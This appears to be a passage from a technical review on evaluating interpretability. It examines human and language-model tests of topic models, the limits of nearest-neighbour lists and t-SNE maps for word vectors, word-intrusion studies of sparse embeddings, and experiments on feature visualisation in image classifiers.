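Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, object that the standard tests don't resemble the way researchers use topics. An analyst typically writes her own label for a topic, often after reading some of its documents. They describe four things that people may mean when they call a topic interpretable:

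- People can label its top words.
- Different people give its top words the same label.
- People can easily label the documents that best represent it.
- The label for the words matches the label for the documents.

They tested coherence scores against all four, using 123,629 tweets with the hashtag #Auspol, where people discuss Australian politics in slang and abbreviations. They compared LDA with MetaLDA, a model that uses word vectors to cope with short texts. Four experts from across the political spectrum read the top ten words of each topic and wrote a label, or "NA" if they couldn't think of one, giving 3,120 answers in total. Earlier studies had often asked people only whether they *could* label a topic, which people are poor at predicting.

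None of the coherence scores, which included UMass, C_v and NPMI, correlated significantly with the number of experts who could label a topic or with how often the experts' labels agreed. The LDA topic "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron" had the ninth-highest NPMI out of 60, but the experts couldn't label it.

The number of experts who can label a topic is a coarse measure, because it only runs from 0 to 4. If most topics get four labels, there is little variation for a score to predict. The number did correlate with agreement on the labels, at 0.48 to 0.70 for models with 60 topics, so it isn't pure noise. However, both measures come from the same answers.

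For the documents, two experts read the 30 most representative tweets for each of 120 topics, agreed on a label and rated how hard it was to find one. The researchers then scored how well this label matched the one for the topic's top words. One topic's top words, "law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control, freedom, rule, protect, legislation", had received the label "Gun control", but its tweets were about the Foreign Interference Act. Someone who judged only the words could have rated this topic highly and been wrong about its contents.

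Coherence scores also mostly failed to predict the document results. The exceptions involved NPMI computed from 760,000 news articles by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Among the top quarter of LDA topics, its correlation with how well the two labels matched was 0.83. Among the bottom 15%, its correlation with how easily the experts could label the tweets was −0.82, so the tweets were harder to label when coherence was higher. These groups contain only 15 and nine topics respectively, and the researchers tried many combinations of scores, models and groups, so both results could be luck. They are weak evidence that a reference corpus on the same subject may help.

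The experts tended to agree more on labels when a model had more topics, and they often found smaller topics easier to label. But in the philosophy study, intrusion accuracy usually fell as the number of topics grew. The collections and judges were different, but a researcher choosing the number of topics could end up with more by using the labelling task than by using the intrusion task.

Even the number of topics averaged changed which model had the higher coherence score. Doogan and Buntine found that MetaLDA had a higher NPMI than LDA when they averaged only the best 20% or 50% of topics, but a lower one when they averaged all of them.

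The evidence from one hashtag and a few experts shows that coherence scores validated on news and encyclopedia articles can fail on the kind of text many social scientists study, but it is too limited to show how often coherence scores fail.

### Stability and human categories

*Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* examines what people need from a topic model in practice, using a random sample of 50 papers from outside computer science that applied topic models to text. In 94% of them, the purpose was to discover categories in a collection for people to use, and 64% also used the topic shares to classify individual texts.

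Social scientists have long sorted texts by hand, a method called *content analysis*. Several people read a sample of texts, agree on a set of categories, and then apply them to the rest. They trust the result only if each person would make the same choices again and different people make similar choices. The researchers apply both requirements to topic models, treating a model as one more person sorting the texts.

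To measure stability, they fitted each model ten times with different settings. They matched the topics from every pair of runs as well as possible and computed the distance between the matched topics' ranked word lists, which is 0 for identical lists. To measure agreement with people, they assigned each document to the topic with the largest share in it and compared the resulting groups with existing human-made categories. They used 14,000 Wikipedia articles in 279 categories and 32,000 summaries of US Congress bills in 114 categories.

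One of their measures of agreement is the *adjusted Rand index*. It is based on how often, across all pairs of documents, the model and the people agree on whether the two belong in the same group. The score is corrected for chance, so 0 is the level expected from random grouping and 1 is perfect agreement.

The study compares LDA with D-VAE and three other neural models. Scholar can take extra information about documents into account, Scholar+KD adds knowledge from a language model, and the Contextualized Topic Model uses a language model's representation of each document. These are the averages for 50 topics and a vocabulary of 15,000 words:

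| Model | Distance between runs, bills | Distance between runs, Wikipedia | Rand index, bills | Rand index, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Contextualized Topic Model | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| D-VAE | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Scholar | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Scholar+KD | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

LDA had the most stable word lists in all 16 combinations of collection, vocabulary and number of topics. It also matched human categories clearly better than the other models on the bills, but its advantage on Wikipedia was small, and the Contextualized Topic Model did slightly better there with 200 topics.

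A topic about storms was more stable in LDA than in D-VAE. Across LDA's ten runs, its top words always included "tropical", "storm", "hurricane" and "winds". In one D-VAE run, the list began "tropical, mph, storm, hurricane, winds", and in the most different run it included "southwestward", "depressions", "dissipation" and "intensifying". A meteorologist could recognise the same subject in both lists, but a social scientist who had run the model only once would have based her category on whichever list she got.

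When only the random starting point varied and the other settings were fixed at sensible values, the neural models improved, though LDA still did better in most comparisons. Grouping similar topics from the ten runs and averaging them produced a combined model that agreed with the human categories better than the median run did in 97% of comparisons, so the instability can be partly fixed.

Of 35 recent papers that introduced neural topic models, none compared the models' stability and only six compared their topics with human categories.

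Stability doesn't measure meaning, and the researchers call their criteria necessary but not sufficient. The Rand index also rewards agreement with one particular set of categories. A model that grouped bills by the region they affect could produce perfectly clear topics and still score badly if the official categories were based on policy area.

### Applying a topic to new documents

Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, designed a test that needs no existing categories. Each participant works on one topic, in three steps:

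1. **Label.** The participant reads the topic's top 15 words and seven documents in which the topic is prominent, then writes a name for the category.
2. **Fit.** The participant sees seven other documents, one at a time. These range from documents with a large share of the topic to one with almost none. The participant scores how well each fits the category, from 1 to 5.
3. **Rank.** The participant puts the same seven documents in order, from most to least representative of the category.

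A topic does well if people's scores and rankings of documents follow the topic shares the model gave them. The test therefore covers both naming a topic and predicting from that name. People can also fail the test, because they have to apply their label to documents they hadn't seen when they wrote it.

The researchers compared LDA, the Contextualized Topic Model and BERTopic on the collections of Wikipedia articles and bills. They sampled eight topics per model from each collection, 48 in all, and recruited at least four online workers per topic. They included an Amazon review of kitchen sponges to catch careless workers. After filtering, each topic had answers from at least three people.

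This table gives the agreement between people, corrected for chance:

| Source of the topics | Fit, Wikipedia | Rank, Wikipedia | Fit, bills | Rank, bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Contextualized Topic Model | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

A pilot study also included six groups of articles built from Wikipedia's own categories. Agreement on these was 0.80 for fit and 0.86 for rank, so people can do the task consistently when the category is clear. Agreement on the bills was much lower. Some of those topics may have been worse, but the workers may also have lacked the background to judge legislation.

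On the Wikipedia topics, people's judgements followed LDA's topic shares most closely and BERTopic's least, and the correlation was negative for several BERTopic topics. Yet BERTopic had ranked first and LDA fourth when philosophy students did word intrusion. The two studies used different collections and settings, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A plausible reason for the difference is that BERTopic puts each document in a single group and only approximates topic shares, so it can miss documents that people think belong to a topic even when the topic's word list is clear.

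The three-step test is better evidence than word intrusion for someone who wants to sort documents, because it resembles that work. Word intrusion is enough to support a claim about word lists, but researchers often draw conclusions about documents from clear word lists, and word intrusion can't justify those conclusions.

### Language models as raters and intruder-finders

All of these tests need people, and repeating them for every new model is expensive. In 2023, two groups gave the simpler tasks to ChatGPT. Rahimi and colleagues asked it to name a topic and list every word that didn't belong. If it rejected two words out of ten, the topic scored 0.8. They called this intrusion but hadn't planted an intruder, so there was no correct answer to check ChatGPT against.

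Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT versions of the original human tasks. They used the 300 topics from the 2021 experiment and compared its answers with those of the workers. These are the rank correlations across both collections, with NPMI and C_v in their best settings:

| Method | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with intrusion results |
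|---|---|---|
| NPMI | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| C_v | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| ChatGPT | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Other people | 0.65 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT's ratings were clearly better than the coherence scores and nearly as close to people's ratings as another group of people's would be. A correlation of 0.59 means that ChatGPT and people would prefer the same topic in about 71% of pairs, compared with 65% for NPMI. (This again assumes bell curves.)

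ChatGPT did no better than NPMI at predicting people's intrusion results, even though it found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%. Similar average accuracy doesn't show that ChatGPT is a good substitute for people, because the two may succeed on different topics. If people found the intruder in 71 topics out of 100 and a language model found it in 72, as few as 43 topics could be ones where both succeeded.

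Stammbach and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could help choose the number of topics. They fitted LDA with between 20 and 400 topics and compared each model's document groups with human categories. ChatGPT's ratings of the word lists didn't predict which models matched those categories. A better method was to have ChatGPT label the ten most representative documents of each topic and check how many received the same label. For the bills, choosing by the ratings gave 100 topics, whereas choosing by the document labels gave 20, which was also the number that best matched the human categories. The researchers had used the bills to develop their prompt, which partly explains this success, but the document labels also did better than the ratings on Wikipedia.

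### Comparing keywords

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, use a language model in a different way. They take the ten words that a topic model considers most probable for a document, given its topics, and compare them with five keywords that a language model picks after reading the document. The simplest score is

number of shared words / total length of the two lists.

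One document is a question about software that installs a driver on a magneto-optical disc. The language model's keywords were "formatting, magneto-optical, driver, disc, incompatible". A neural topic model's list included "driver" and "disc", so it scored 2/15, or about 0.13. LDA's list included "drive" and "disk" but none of the exact keywords, so it scored 0. To avoid penalising such near misses, other versions of the score compare meanings using word vectors.

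The researchers checked the language model's keywords on a collection in which people had already chosen keywords for each document. They scored LDA's words against both sets of keywords, and the two scores correlated at 0.50 to 0.68, depending on the version. They also asked three people for keywords for 200 documents from two other collections. On the version with the best match, replacing people's keywords with the language model's changed the score by 3% for one collection and 15% for the other.

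This is reasonable evidence that a language model can replace people in choosing keywords. It doesn't show that people will understand a topic with a high score, because nobody in these tests judged a topic. The scores correlated only weakly with NPMI and topic diversity, and recent neural models showed little improvement over LDA.

### Can a language model replace a person?

In the PROXANN study, Hoyle and colleagues had six language models repeat the three steps. Each model wrote a label from the same words and documents, then scored how well the other documents fitted it. It is hard to ask for a ranking of seven documents in one prompt, so the models compared them in pairs, which takes 21 comparisons. The models repeated the whole process five times, so each topic needs 145 prompts. This takes more computation than NPMI, but it is practical for topic models with many topics.

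The researchers then left out one person at a time and checked whether the language model or that person was closer to everyone else's answers. On Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, had a 0.56 probability of doing at least as well as a random person on a document for fit and 0.68 for rank. On the bills, the probabilities were 0.65 and 0.71. For Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open model, the probabilities for fit were only 0.22 and 0.30, so a researcher can't assume that every language model can stand in for a person.

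GPT-4o mini had the greater advantage on the bills, where people agreed with one another less. This weakens the comparison, because the more people disagree, the easier it is to match the group as well as a single member does. Each worker had judged only one topic, so the researchers also had to combine answers from different people into artificial annotators.

A harder question is whether a language model can tell which topics are better. People's answers give every topic a score, namely how closely their judgements of the documents follow its topic shares. The researchers ranked the 24 topics from each collection by this score and compared the order with the one from each automatic method. The table gives Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders:

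| Method | Fit, Wikipedia | Fit, bills | Rank, Wikipedia | Rank, bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| One person | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The language models did about as well as a single person and better than NPMI, which was no help. The figures are imprecise, though, because they come from 24 topics with seven documents each, and on the bills one person's judgements predict the others' poorly. A language model that ranks these topics as well as one person still puts many pairs in the wrong order.

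Disagreement between people is often a sign of a bad topic, and a single language model can't reproduce it. In the PROXANN study, topics with low agreement tended to be too broad or to mix several themes. Asking one model five times isn't the same as asking five people, because its answers all draw on the same knowledge and tendencies.

A language model may have more knowledge of a subject than the user does. The researchers suspect that this is why language models gave some Wikipedia topics more specific labels than the workers did, and why those labels were too specific. A language model that can define "basidia" could rate the fungus topic as highly as a mycologist would. That rating is useful if mycologists will read the topics, but misleading if the public will.

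The validation so far also covers few collections, all of them in English and several drawn from Wikipedia. None of these studies tested language models on anything like the #Auspol tweets, where expert judgements and coherence scores did not agree at all. The language models they tested are now old. Newer ones may match human judgements better, but researchers would have to test that again with people.

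Developers are already using language models to support claims about new topic models. *S2WTM* (2025), which introduces a neural one, uses GPT-4 as a "proxy for human interpretability". On 20 topics from 20 Newsgroups, GPT-4 gave the new model's topics an average rating of 2.7 out of 3, the highest in the comparison. GPT-4 also did the intrusion task, but ChatGPT had predicted people's results on that task no better than NPMI did. The ratings are more useful evidence than another coherence score, but 20 topics from one collection can't show that the new model is better in general.

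*Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) builds topics from SAE features instead of words. A language model compared two topics at a time and judged which described the documents better, and it consistently chose the new topics across eight collections. Language models also write the descriptions of the features that make up these topics. If the judge is biased towards that kind of wording, it could favour the new topics for reasons that don't apply to human readers.

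## What do nearest-neighbour lists and two-dimensional maps show about word vectors?

People can judge a topic directly by reading its top words. Researchers who work with word vectors more often choose a word and list the words with the most similar vectors, or draw a map that places similar words close together. Both displays show where words lie relative to one another, but not what the individual dimensions mean. A reader who sees a sensible list may still assume that the whole representation is interpretable.

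### How to make a neighbour list

A researcher picks a word, computes the cosine between its vector and every other vector in the vocabulary, sorts the results and prints the top few words, usually ten. For two words *a* and *b*,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b).

Here is a made-up vocabulary of four words with two numbers each. The last column is for the next step of the argument.

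| Word | Vector | Cosine with "cat" | Vector after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (10, 0) | 1 | (8, −6) |
| dog | (12, 5) | 0.92 | (12.6, −3.2) |
| bus | (5, 12) | 0.38 | (11.2, 6.6) |
| car | (0, 10) | 0 | (6, 8) |

For "cat" and "dog", the cosine is (10 × 12 + 0 × 5) / (10 × 13) = 120/130, or about 0.92. The neighbour list of "cat" is therefore "dog, bus, car". "Bus" comes second only because no closer word is left. Sorting always produces a top ten, even for a word with no close relatives, so a list is more informative when it includes the cosines.

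A good nearest-neighbour list shows that the model has placed one word near related words, but it doesn't test the rest of the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 15,000 words, a table of five lists covers one word in 3,000. If the author chose those five words after seeing their lists, the lists may be better than typical ones.

### Why neighbours can't show what a dimension means

In the example, the first dimension looks like "animals", because its top words are "dog" and "cat". Now turn all four vectors clockwise by about 37 degrees:

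new first number = 0.8 × first + 0.6 × second

new second number = −0.6 × first + 0.8 × second

This gives the last column of the table. The top words of the first dimension are now "dog" and "bus", so it no longer has an animal theme. But the cosine between "cat" and "dog" is still (8 × 12.6 + 6 × 3.2) / (10 × 13) = 120/130. Turning all the vectors together doesn't change the angle between any two of them, so every neighbour list stays the same.

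The same is true in 300 dimensions. Vectors whose dimensions all have clear meanings can be rotated until none of the dimensions does, and the neighbour lists stay exactly the same. Good neighbour lists are therefore no evidence about whether the dimensions have clear meanings.

The training used by *word2vec* and *GloVe*, two widely used programs for making word vectors, does not favour lining up meanings with dimensions. Both programs use a second set of vectors for the words around each word, and fit the two sets to the text through sums of products like the one in the cosine formula. Rotating both sets together leaves these sums, and therefore the fit, unchanged.

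Methods that favour zeros do distinguish between rotations. A common penalty adds up all the numbers in the vectors, ignoring minus signs. For the four words in the table, the total is 54 before the rotation and 61.6 after it, so training with this penalty would favour the original vectors. This is one reason to expect sparse vectors to have clearer dimensions, but only a test of the dimensions can show whether people find them clearer.

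### Word intrusion for dimensions

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell adapted word intrusion, the odd-one-out test for topics, to word vectors in 2012. Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues credit them with the main ideas behind later methods, namely using vectors with many dimensions, mostly zeros and no negative numbers (*Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, 2022).

In the usual version, people see a dimension's four top words and an intruder, so someone who guesses is right 20% of the time.

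Faruqui and colleagues gave three judges 100 word-intrusion questions about ordinary, or *dense*, vectors and 100 about their sparse versions. The judges found 57% of the intruders for the dense vectors and 71% for the sparse ones, and each judge did better on the sparse vectors. From each of four sets of vectors, the researchers chose the 25 dimensions whose values varied most across the vocabulary. These dimensions may be clearer than a random sample would be.

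Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, ran a larger test with randomly sampled dimensions. SPINE is an early sparse autoencoder for word vectors. It turns 300 numbers per word into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, with one penalty for dimensions that are active on too many words and another for values that are neither close to 0 nor close to 1. The researchers tested 300 dimensions of each kind of vector, and three online workers answered each question. These are the shares of questions on which the majority found the intruder:

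| Starting vectors | Dense original | 2015 sparse method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

With 300 questions, the result for dense GloVe vectors is consistent with guessing, and the word2vec result is only slightly above chance. The top words for one GloVe dimension were "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational", while those for a SPINE dimension were "mathematical, equations, theory, quantum".

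Nearby words in the dense GloVe and word2vec vectors nevertheless form coherent groups, as Subramanian and colleagues stress. They measured this by comparing the cosines between word vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. Converting word2vec vectors with SPINE made the dimensions much easier to interpret, raising accuracy on word intrusion from 26% to 75%, but it made the similarities between words slightly less accurate, lowering the correlation with people's ratings from 0.68 to 0.63.

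A model's dimensions can be easy to interpret even when its neighbour lists are useless. In an extreme case, a model would have one dimension for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for that word and 0 for all others. Every dimension would have an obvious meaning, but the cosine between any two different words would be zero, so no word would be a nearer neighbour than any other. Subramanian and colleagues found a milder tradeoff in SPINE. With 2,000 or more dimensions, its dimensions became even clearer, but its vectors did much worse on practical language tasks.

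The results for the 2015 method are far below the 71% that its creators reported. The two studies differ in how they selected dimensions, in some of the starting vectors and in the number of sparse dimensions, so the drop has no single clear cause. The random sample is better evidence for claims about typical dimensions.

The comparison between the two sparse methods is less fair. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings with an automatic coherence score, but for the older method they used the recommended settings, which its creators had tuned to match ratings of word similarity. SPINE's results still give some support to coherence scores, because the researchers chose a model partly by its score and people then did well on a random sample of its dimensions. However, they didn't ask people to judge versions with lower scores, so how much the score contributed is unknown.

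### A harder test in French

SPINE's vocabulary had only 15,000 common words. Prouteau and colleagues tested it on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, alongside their own method, SINr. SINr links words that occur together, divides the resulting network into communities of closely linked words, and uses a word's links to each community as its vector. The researchers tested two versions, with 22,807 and 4,708 dimensions.

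In each task, nineteen master's students in language processing saw three top words and an intruder. They could mark one word as the intruder, mark several as possible intruders, or say they saw none. They found the intruder without hesitation in 36% of tasks for SPINE and in 31% and 35% for the two versions of SINr. Counting tasks in which they hesitated between the intruder and another word raises these figures to 56%, 53% and 60%.

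For SPINE, the students confidently chose the right word in 36% of tasks and a wrong one in 14%, so about 72% of their confident choices were correct. The 36% isn't directly comparable with the 25% expected from guessing among four words, because the students didn't have to guess. In another 19% of tasks, they saw no connection between any of the four words. Many dimensions evidently have a theme that people can recognise, but a substantial minority don't.

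Prouteau and colleagues attribute the lower results mainly to the large vocabulary, which includes many rare words. That is plausible, but the language, answer options and judges also changed. They also tested no dense vectors, so the experiment can't show how much the sparse methods improved on ordinary French vectors. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) reports results for SPINE and the smaller SINr that appear to come from the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

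All of these studies use one fixed vector per word. Newer language models compute a different vector each time a word occurs, and current text-embedding models produce one vector for a whole passage. Comparable tests of the dimensions of these newer vectors seem to be rare. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, published in 2026, cites four studies that used word intrusion on word vectors, the latest from 2022, but the students in its own study judged only topics. The accuracies from the older studies can't be assumed to hold for newer models, though the rotation argument still applies because it holds for any vectors that people compare by cosine.

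### Lists that change between runs

Rotating the vectors doesn't change neighbour lists, but retraining the same model can change the lists a great deal. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, define a word's *stability* as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two sets of vectors have in common. They trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, changing only the random starting point, and compared the neighbours of "international". The three pairs of lists shared four, three and five words, for an average stability of 40%.

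Only "metropolitan" and "national" were in all three lists. One list also contained "folk" and "chairwoman", another "chicago" and "whitney", and the third "jazz" and "institute".

Wendlandt and colleagues compared 2,521 words across many sets of vectors. Average stability was 30% for nouns and 47% for numerals, the most stable class. These comparisons include vectors from different algorithms and different text collections, so the averages overstate the instability caused by a new random start alone. GloVe was the most stable of the three algorithms, and word2vec was much less stable.

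Instability matters less for some uses than for others. When the researchers used word vectors in a program that labels parts of speech, further training moved the less stable vectors more and seemed to compensate for their instability, but a person reading a neighbour list sees the vectors without that correction.

Historians and social scientists are especially exposed, because they sometimes read neighbour lists as evidence of how a group of people used a word. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, tested four algorithms on six fairly small collections, including court opinions, newspaper articles and internet posts. They trained repeatedly in three ways:

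- **Fixed:** the same documents in the same order, so any differences come from the algorithm.
- **Shuffled:** the same documents in a random order.
- **Bootstrap:** a random sample as large as the original collection, in which a document can appear several times or not at all. On average, about 37% of the documents are missing from such a sample.

The top-ten lists for the same word sometimes had no words in common across bootstrap samples. The lists varied more for smaller collections and longer documents. For example, a defendant's name may occur dozens of times in one court opinion and nowhere else, so leaving out that opinion removes the name altogether.

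The bootstrap is the right test for someone who wants to learn about the writers rather than one particular set of files. The surviving documents are only a sample of what they wrote, and a conclusion that depends on a few of those documents is fragile. Retraining on identical files would not reveal that dependence. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging the cosines over many bootstrap samples, which gave stable results in every case they tested. Averaging makes a neighbour list much better evidence about the chosen word, though it doesn't make the dimensions any more interpretable.

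### Two-dimensional maps

A map shows many words at once, but it has to reduce hundreds of numbers per word to two, which makes some distortion unavoidable. For example, 301 points can all be the same distance from one another in 300 dimensions, but at most three can on a flat page.

A popular method for drawing such maps is *t-SNE*, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It works in three steps:

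1. Convert each word's distances to the other words into probabilities, with nearly all the probability going to its nearest neighbours. A setting called *perplexity* determines roughly how many neighbours count. (Here the researcher chooses the perplexity, whereas for a topic model it is a result.)
2. Place the words at random on a plane and compute similar probabilities from their positions there.
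3. Move the words little by little until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible.

The mismatch measure in the last step heavily penalises separating close neighbours but hardly penalises placing unrelated words near each other. Distances between groups on the finished map can therefore be misleading.

Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson showed how t-SNE's settings affect its maps in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016). They drew 500 random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions, so there were no real clusters. With perplexity set to 2, the map still seemed to show dramatic clusters. They also mapped 100 points in two well-separated groups. Both groups were visible at perplexities between 5 and 50, but they merged at 100. That value is too high for 100 points, so the merging is avoidable, but a reader who sees only the finished map can't tell whether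 its author avoided it. In another example, one group was ten times as spread out as the other, but they appeared about the same size on the map.

An author who tries several settings and publishes the most attractive map is hand-picking an example, even if the map includes every word. Showing t-SNE maps at several perplexities and from several random starts would give readers a better idea of which clusters are real. The author can also check an apparent cluster by comparing distances within it and around it in the original vectors. Even a cluster that passes these checks is evidence only about which words are close together, because t-SNE works from the distances between vectors, which stay the same when the vectors are rotated.

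## What do pictures of a vision unit's preferences show?

Neighbour lists and maps compare whole vectors, so they can't show what a single dimension stands for. Researchers who study image classifiers usually look at one unit at a time, by collecting pictures that strongly activate it.

Many of these classifiers are *convolutional networks*, which slide small filters over a photograph, then slide more filters over the results, layer after layer. The responses of one filter at all positions make up a *channel*. Researchers often treat a channel as one unit and use its average response as the unit's activation.

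### Photographs and synthetic pictures

The simpler display uses real photographs. A researcher runs a large collection, usually ImageNet (a standard set of more than a million labelled photographs), through the network and shows the few that activate the unit most. These top-activating examples are the counterpart of a topic's top words. They can be ambiguous because some things nearly always appear together. If they all show dogs' faces, the unit may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes.

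*Feature visualisation* is meant to solve this problem by making a picture especially for the unit:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat this, typically hundreds of times.

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published the best-known version in 2017. Its supporters argue that the picture isolates what causes the unit to respond. If a unit responds to photos of dogs only because of the eyes, the picture should fill with eyes and leave out the rest of the dog.

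But the basic procedure produces noisy patterns, so researchers add corrections, such as slightly shifting and rotating the image between steps. They refined these corrections mostly on one network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), until the pictures looked good. The pictures therefore depend on both the unit and the researchers' idea of a good picture.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether natural images or feature visualizations help people predict how a GoogLeNet unit responds. Participants see up to nine reference images that excite the unit strongly and, in most versions, an equal number that excite it very weakly. They then pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, excites the unit more.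 Guessing would be right half of the time.

Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second experiment, one strong | 73% | 64% |

People did little better than chance without any reference images, so both displays helped. Photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. People were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

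Part of each score comes from lucky guesses. If people either know the answer or guess, 92% correct means they knew it in 84% of trials, and 82% correct means they knew it in 64%.

One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage here, because the two new images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer if the goal is to understand a classifier's ordinary behaviour, but synthetic pictures might still be better for other purposes.

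The first experiment also compared randomly selected units with hand-picked ones, most of which came from the 2017 work by Olah and colleagues. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant for either kind of picture. Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor concern here. But ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and a test that uses only the most extreme photographs may be too easy to reveal one.

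People can also pass this test without being able to name what the unit responds to. The researchers write that they were often surprised that participants found the right photograph, and that they don't know how the participants did it.

### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the claim about causes more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took photographs that strongly excite a unit and made two copies of each, with a square covering part of the image. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more. If a picture shows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes, people should know that covering the eyes reduces the activation more than covering the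 tail.

The researchers recruited 323 online workers and analysed 50 who passed their attention checks in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for the important part | 66–67% |

Synthetic pictures helped people make correct predictions, but no more than the alternatives did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a measure called *explanation utility*, which is the share of people's predictions that are correct with an explanation minus the share that are correct without one. For synthetic pictures, it is only 0.07 here.

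People score above 50% without any pictures because they can guess sensibly. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is easier to see gives 63%, with no knowledge of the unit. Two of the researchers did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers, so careless answers can't explain the low scores.

The test has limits. A square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part that matters, and people did better when the two copies differed more in activation. The margins of error were about four points, so the study can't rule out a small advantage for synthetic pictures, but it gives good reason to doubt the large advantage that supporters of these pictures expected.

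### Larger and newer networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and later networks classify images far more accurately. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph test on nine networks to find out whether the later networks' units are also easier to interpret. The smallest network, GoogLeNet, has 6.8 million adjustable numbers and the largest, ConvNeXt-B, has 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly selected units, and about 76,000 of those answers passed all the quality checks.

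With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Scores were slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. The researchers made no synthetic pictures for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted method for doing so. For every network tested with both, photographs helped people more than synthetic pictures. One of these networks had been trained to resist tiny misleading changes to images, which others had expected to produce better synthetic pictures. The training did improve them, but photographs still helped more.

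The researchers then made the test harder for two networks. They kept the reference images but replaced the two extreme photographs with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. In a collection of a million photographs, about 10,000 excite the unit more strongly than one at that percentile. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic pictures. A unit that people had found easy in the original test was not necessarily easy in the harder one.

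This test would be unfair if strong and very strong responses came from two different kinds of behaviour. The researchers found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which makes that less likely, although two kinds of image with overlapping activations could also produce a single peak. Either way, someone who names a unit from the nine photographs that activate it most has little evidence about the thousands that activate it slightly less.

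### An automatic score built on people's answers

Testing every unit in GoogLeNet this way would cost about $25,000. The 2023 study therefore published its human answers so that others could use them to develop automatic scores. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) used them to develop the *Machine Interpretability Score*, in which a program instead of a person takes the two-photograph test.

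The program relies on DreamSim, a neural network that other researchers had trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images are. It works in four steps:

1. Measure how similar each of the two new photographs is, on average, to the strong reference images and to the weak ones.
2. For each new photograph, subtract its similarity to the weak images from its similarity to the strong ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the photograph that truly excites the unit and Δ₋ for the other.
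3. Convert the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))), where α is a constant.
4. Average this probability over 20 tests of the same unit.

Suppose the right photograph has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong images and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the wrong photograph has 0.30 and 0.35. Then Δ₊ is 0.20, Δ₋ is −0.05 and their difference is 0.25. If α were 8, the probability of a correct choice would be 0.88. If the two photographs were equally close to both sets, the probability would be 0.5.

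Zimmermann and colleagues used 5% of the human-tested units to set α, the only number they fitted to the human results. Across all the units, the score's correlation with people's accuracy was 0.80. Each unit had only about 30 human answers, and they estimate that the noise from so few answers would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82. When they averaged the results for each network, the correlation was 0.98.

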